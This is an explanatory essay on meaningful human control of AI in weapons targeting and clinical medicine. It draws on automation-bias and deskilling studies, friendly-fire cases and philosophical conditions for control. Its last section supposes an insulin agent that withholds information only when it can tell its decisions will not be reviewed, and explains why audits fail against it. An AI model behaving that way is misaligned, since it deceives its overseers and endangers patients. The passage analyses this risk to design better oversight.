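The three usual arrangements put the person's decision at different moments, so they fail in different ways.

| Arrangement | What the person does | When the person needs time | How control slips away |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each action | Before every action | Approval becomes a habit |
| On the loop | Watches and can stop the system | Between the first sign of trouble and the harm | Attention drifts, or the action is over too soon |
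| Out of the loop | Sets limits beforehand | Before the system starts | Conditions change afterwards |

An arrangement further down the table doesn't always give people less control. Wood (2026), a philosopher who defends some uses of weapons that nobody supervises after launch, borrows a distinction between the policy loop, where people write the rules a weapon will follow, and the firing loop, where those rules take effect. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its operator can decide much of what it will hit by sending it out at night, away from building sites. An officer who approves individual shots may have had no say in the rules that selected the targets.

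### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful control, both adapted from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their actions.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Suppose a commander would never knowingly strike a building with children inside. A strike on an empty building meets the condition only if it would not have gone ahead had children been there. A system can therefore produce the right result and still fail the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to separate photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting snow. It did well because most of the wolves stood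 in snow, but it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf.

The reasons can come from the person at the controls or from designers, lawmakers or commanders. The "system" includes the machine, its operators and their screens.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person can be absent when the harm occurs, because responsibility can come from an earlier choice, as it does when a drunk driver causes a crash. If programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon, the condition is not met because nobody has both kinds of understanding.

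Meeting both conditions does not make using a system right. A commander who knowingly chooses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can meet both, and doing so is part of what makes the commander guilty.

### The radiologist's signature and the officer's approval

Suppose a radiologist signs chest X-ray reports that software has drafted. If she studies each image and the referral letter first, a spot on the lung will change the report even when the software missed it. Her reasons will also affect the report, because she might mention a faint shadow in a patient with a history of cancer that she would pass over in someone else. If she has to sign 120 reports an hour, she has 30 seconds for each, and a spot the software missed will probably stay missed, so the signed report would depend almost entirely on the software's draft.

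She knows that patients can hold her responsible, but she also needs to know where the software tends to fail, such as on images from portable machines. If the hospital can't tell her, and the manufacturer's engineers know but consider the final report her job, the arrangement fails the tracing condition as well.

An officer approving targets usually has less to go on than a doctor reading an image, because he can't examine the target as directly. Suppose software nominates a house because phones linked to an armed group were there last week. It shows him a score, an old aerial photograph and a button. A family has since moved back in. He would refuse if he knew, but his screen looks the same whether or not the family is there, so the strike goes ahead in both cases. It therefore fails the tracking condition even though a person approved it. Ten minutes of fresh video from a drone that the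 software doesn't direct could reveal the family and give him a reason to refuse.

Wood argues that systems that recommend targets can leave officers with less control than an autonomous weapon would. A commander planning to launch an autonomous weapon has to think through the targets, bystanders and limits in advance, while an officer who receives a recommendation may defer to it. He accepts that good design and training can prevent this.

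### Control without supervision

A commander might send a Harpy over desert where recent surveillance shows only military radars. She knows which signals it homes in on, that nobody can recall it, and that she will answer for whatever it hits. She would have chosen another area if an airport had been nearby. As long as the desert stays as she believes it to be, this attack seems to meet both conditions, although nobody is in or on the loop.

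Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for such a case. They point out that designers can keep a limited system under control by simplifying its surroundings, for instance by giving driverless cars lanes separate from cyclists. But they doubt that current weapons could meet the tracking condition in the disorder of a modern battlefield. A hospital could make a case like the commander's for software that clears mammograms on its own, provided someone there knows how many cancers it misses and accepts responsibility for the threshold.

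Wood thinks the tracking condition is too demanding. He argues that no law requires a weapon to respond to reasons, and that he controls his office thermostat even though it can't detect that a sick colleague is coming and needs the room warmer. If he forgets to turn it up, he still has control but has used it badly. His objection works if the machine itself must respond to reasons. It is weaker if the people count as part of the system, because a thermostat and an attentive owner together respond well to the colleague's illness.

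The time after launch remains in dispute. If a civilian convoy carrying a radar enters the desert ten minutes after launch, the attack no longer tracks the commander's reasons. On Wood's view, she still controls the weapon, as a soldier controls a grenade without controlling who is behind the wall. The tracking condition is more useful to a designer because it gives a reason to shorten the flight or add a way to call off the attack. Wood's view also assumes that users can reasonably foresee what a weapon will do, and he would exclude weapons that keep learning in the field. That assumption would be harder to justify for a language model planning a drone attack, even if its training had ended.

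### How readily doctors follow bad advice

Experiments in radiology give some idea of how well people supervise AI. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

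| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every reading came with a suggestion, so part of the gap between these figures may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of products in use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment is strong evidence that software can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but it can't show how often this would happen at work. Errors might mislead them less in a clinic because a life is at stake, or more because radiologists stop expecting errors after months without seeing one.

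AI can also mislead people when it fails to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that, with AI, they looked at those cancers less often and for less time.

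If software missed 100 cancers in a large programme, then at the rates in the study, readers who ignored the software would miss 29 of them and readers who relied on it would miss 61. The human check would still catch 39, but a hospital that assumed the two readings were independent would expect it to catch 71. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the real loss could be quite different.

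Doctors defer to people as well as machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. Training doesn't fully solve the problem. In one randomised trial, 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. Those whose advice had been deliberately made wrong in three cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

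According to RSNA, a North American society of radiologists, Dratsch has proposed showing the probability of each output, teaching users how a system reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The second proposal could backfire. Sánchez warns that explanations which software generates after the fact can increase doctors' trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Sánchez prefers doctors to form a view before they see the system's answer. This fits the eye-tracking results, but nobody has shown that it improves patients' outcomes, and it would use up much of the time that hospitals buy the software to save.

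Sweden's MASAI trial is the best evidence that a well-designed division of work can help. Screening caught a larger share of cancers when software allocated the radiologists' readings. That result reflects the combined performance of the radiologists and the software, so it doesn't show how often the radiologists caught the software's mistakes.

### Whether skill survives

A supervisor also has to remain able to do the work. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies, camera examinations of the bowel, done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to help find growths. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the change and 22.4% after it. The study wasn't randomised, so a different mix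 of patients could explain some or all of the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% after it was removed. Their first and last figures did not differ significantly after adjustment for differences between patients.

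The two results conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall to about 23%. AI had also not helped those doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it. Pedersen and colleagues add that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, and that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That is reassuring for a hospital that gives up its software permanently, but if the software fails suddenly, the hospital's doctors will be in the same position as the Polish doctors, because they were relying on it until then.

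### Identifying aircraft

The military evidence on supervision is thinner. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a survey experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. If training has the same effect, a short course could lead a sceptical operator to trust AI too much. But the survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course.

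Horowitz and Kahn defend using members of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel do this kind of identification, and that there is no reason to expect those personnel to differ from the public. That may hold for reading a picture, but it is harder to accept for a crew who believe a missile is coming towards them.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in two separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in its means of telling friend from enemy. Human errors and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings compounded these failures. A Patriot crew can't see the aircraft and has to check the system's judgement on a screen that the same system has labelled, so it has little basis for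 rejecting that judgement.

### Protection, blame, or both

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, regards human judgement as the main protection in close ground combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), he describes authorising fire in August 2009 after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all indicated an enemy approaching. The fire hit the wrong position and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he wants a person to decide, because telling whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb requires inferring intent. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude.

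His own case doesn't favour people over machines as clearly as he suggests, since an experienced officer with several sources in agreement still made the wrong decision. It does support his point about contradictions, because the officer had no source that could have shown him the others were mistaken.

Critics reply that requiring a human check mostly determines who takes the blame. In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the person who takes it a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The term fits the officer with an old photograph and a button. According to Sánchez, doctors have a similar problem because they may be liable both for following wrong advice and for rejecting right advice. By September 2026, the body that handles negligence claims for the health service in England had received its first claims that named AI as a possible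 factor.

Blaming someone can also protect people, if that person can prevent the harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven value the tracing condition partly because a person who expects to answer for an outcome has a motive to prevent it. But an officer who cannot find out that a family has moved in has no way to act on that motive.

The evidence best supports the view that human checks work when people have time and a source of information other than the system, provided they use that information. The British screening readers could see the whole mammogram but still looked less at the cancers the software had missed.

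Human review can also do harm when a system is already accurate. Suppose a supervisor catches half of a system's errors but also overturns 2% of its correct results. If the system is wrong in 200 cases out of 1,000, the supervisor removes 100 errors and adds 16. If it is wrong in only 20, the supervisor removes 10 and adds about 20. An army might reasonably keep the supervisor even in the second case, because postponing a justified strike is usually better than bombing a clinic. A hospital deciding whom to treat for sepsis might not, since both kinds of error can kill.

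Doctors may already be overruling good advice in some settings. Sánchez reports a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, while a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it. If that is right, human checks are most useful where checking is far easier than doing the task.

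### Systems that behave differently when watched

A supervisor is best at catching errors that show in a single case, such as a dose meant for another patient or a tractor labelled as a tank. Other errors appear only across many cases, and finding them takes an audit. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Staff hadn't recognised how poor it was because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

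Audits work less well on a system that behaves differently when someone is watching. Suppose an insulin agent withholds information in 1% of its decisions, and a nurse reviews 300 decisions at random. She has a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad decision. If she recognises only half of the bad ones, her chance of recognising at least one is still 78%. But if the agent can tell which decisions she will review, and withholds nothing in those, her chance is zero however many she reads. Such an agent fails the tracking condition, as the wolf software did, because its good behaviour depends on whether the nurse is checking rather than on what the patient needs.

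Requiring human approval makes this problem worse in one respect, because the agent can always expect someone to see its proposal. A year of faultless proposals would be weak evidence of how it would act without approval. In Utah's prescription pilot, doctors review only the early renewals in each class of medicine. This is a reasonable way to find ordinary errors in software that asks a set of questions. But if an agent could recognise when the reviews had ended, they would test its behaviour only while misconduct was most likely to be caught.

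Hospitals can reduce the difference by logging the agent's decisions where it can't alter them, waiting until the decisions are made to choose which ones to review, and checking the facts independently, such as with a finger-prick test for glucose. Armies can compare a drone's report with video from an aircraft the drone doesn't control. These checks don't help much with an agent that misbehaves only in emergencies, when staff are too busy to check and the harm may be done before anyone opens the log.
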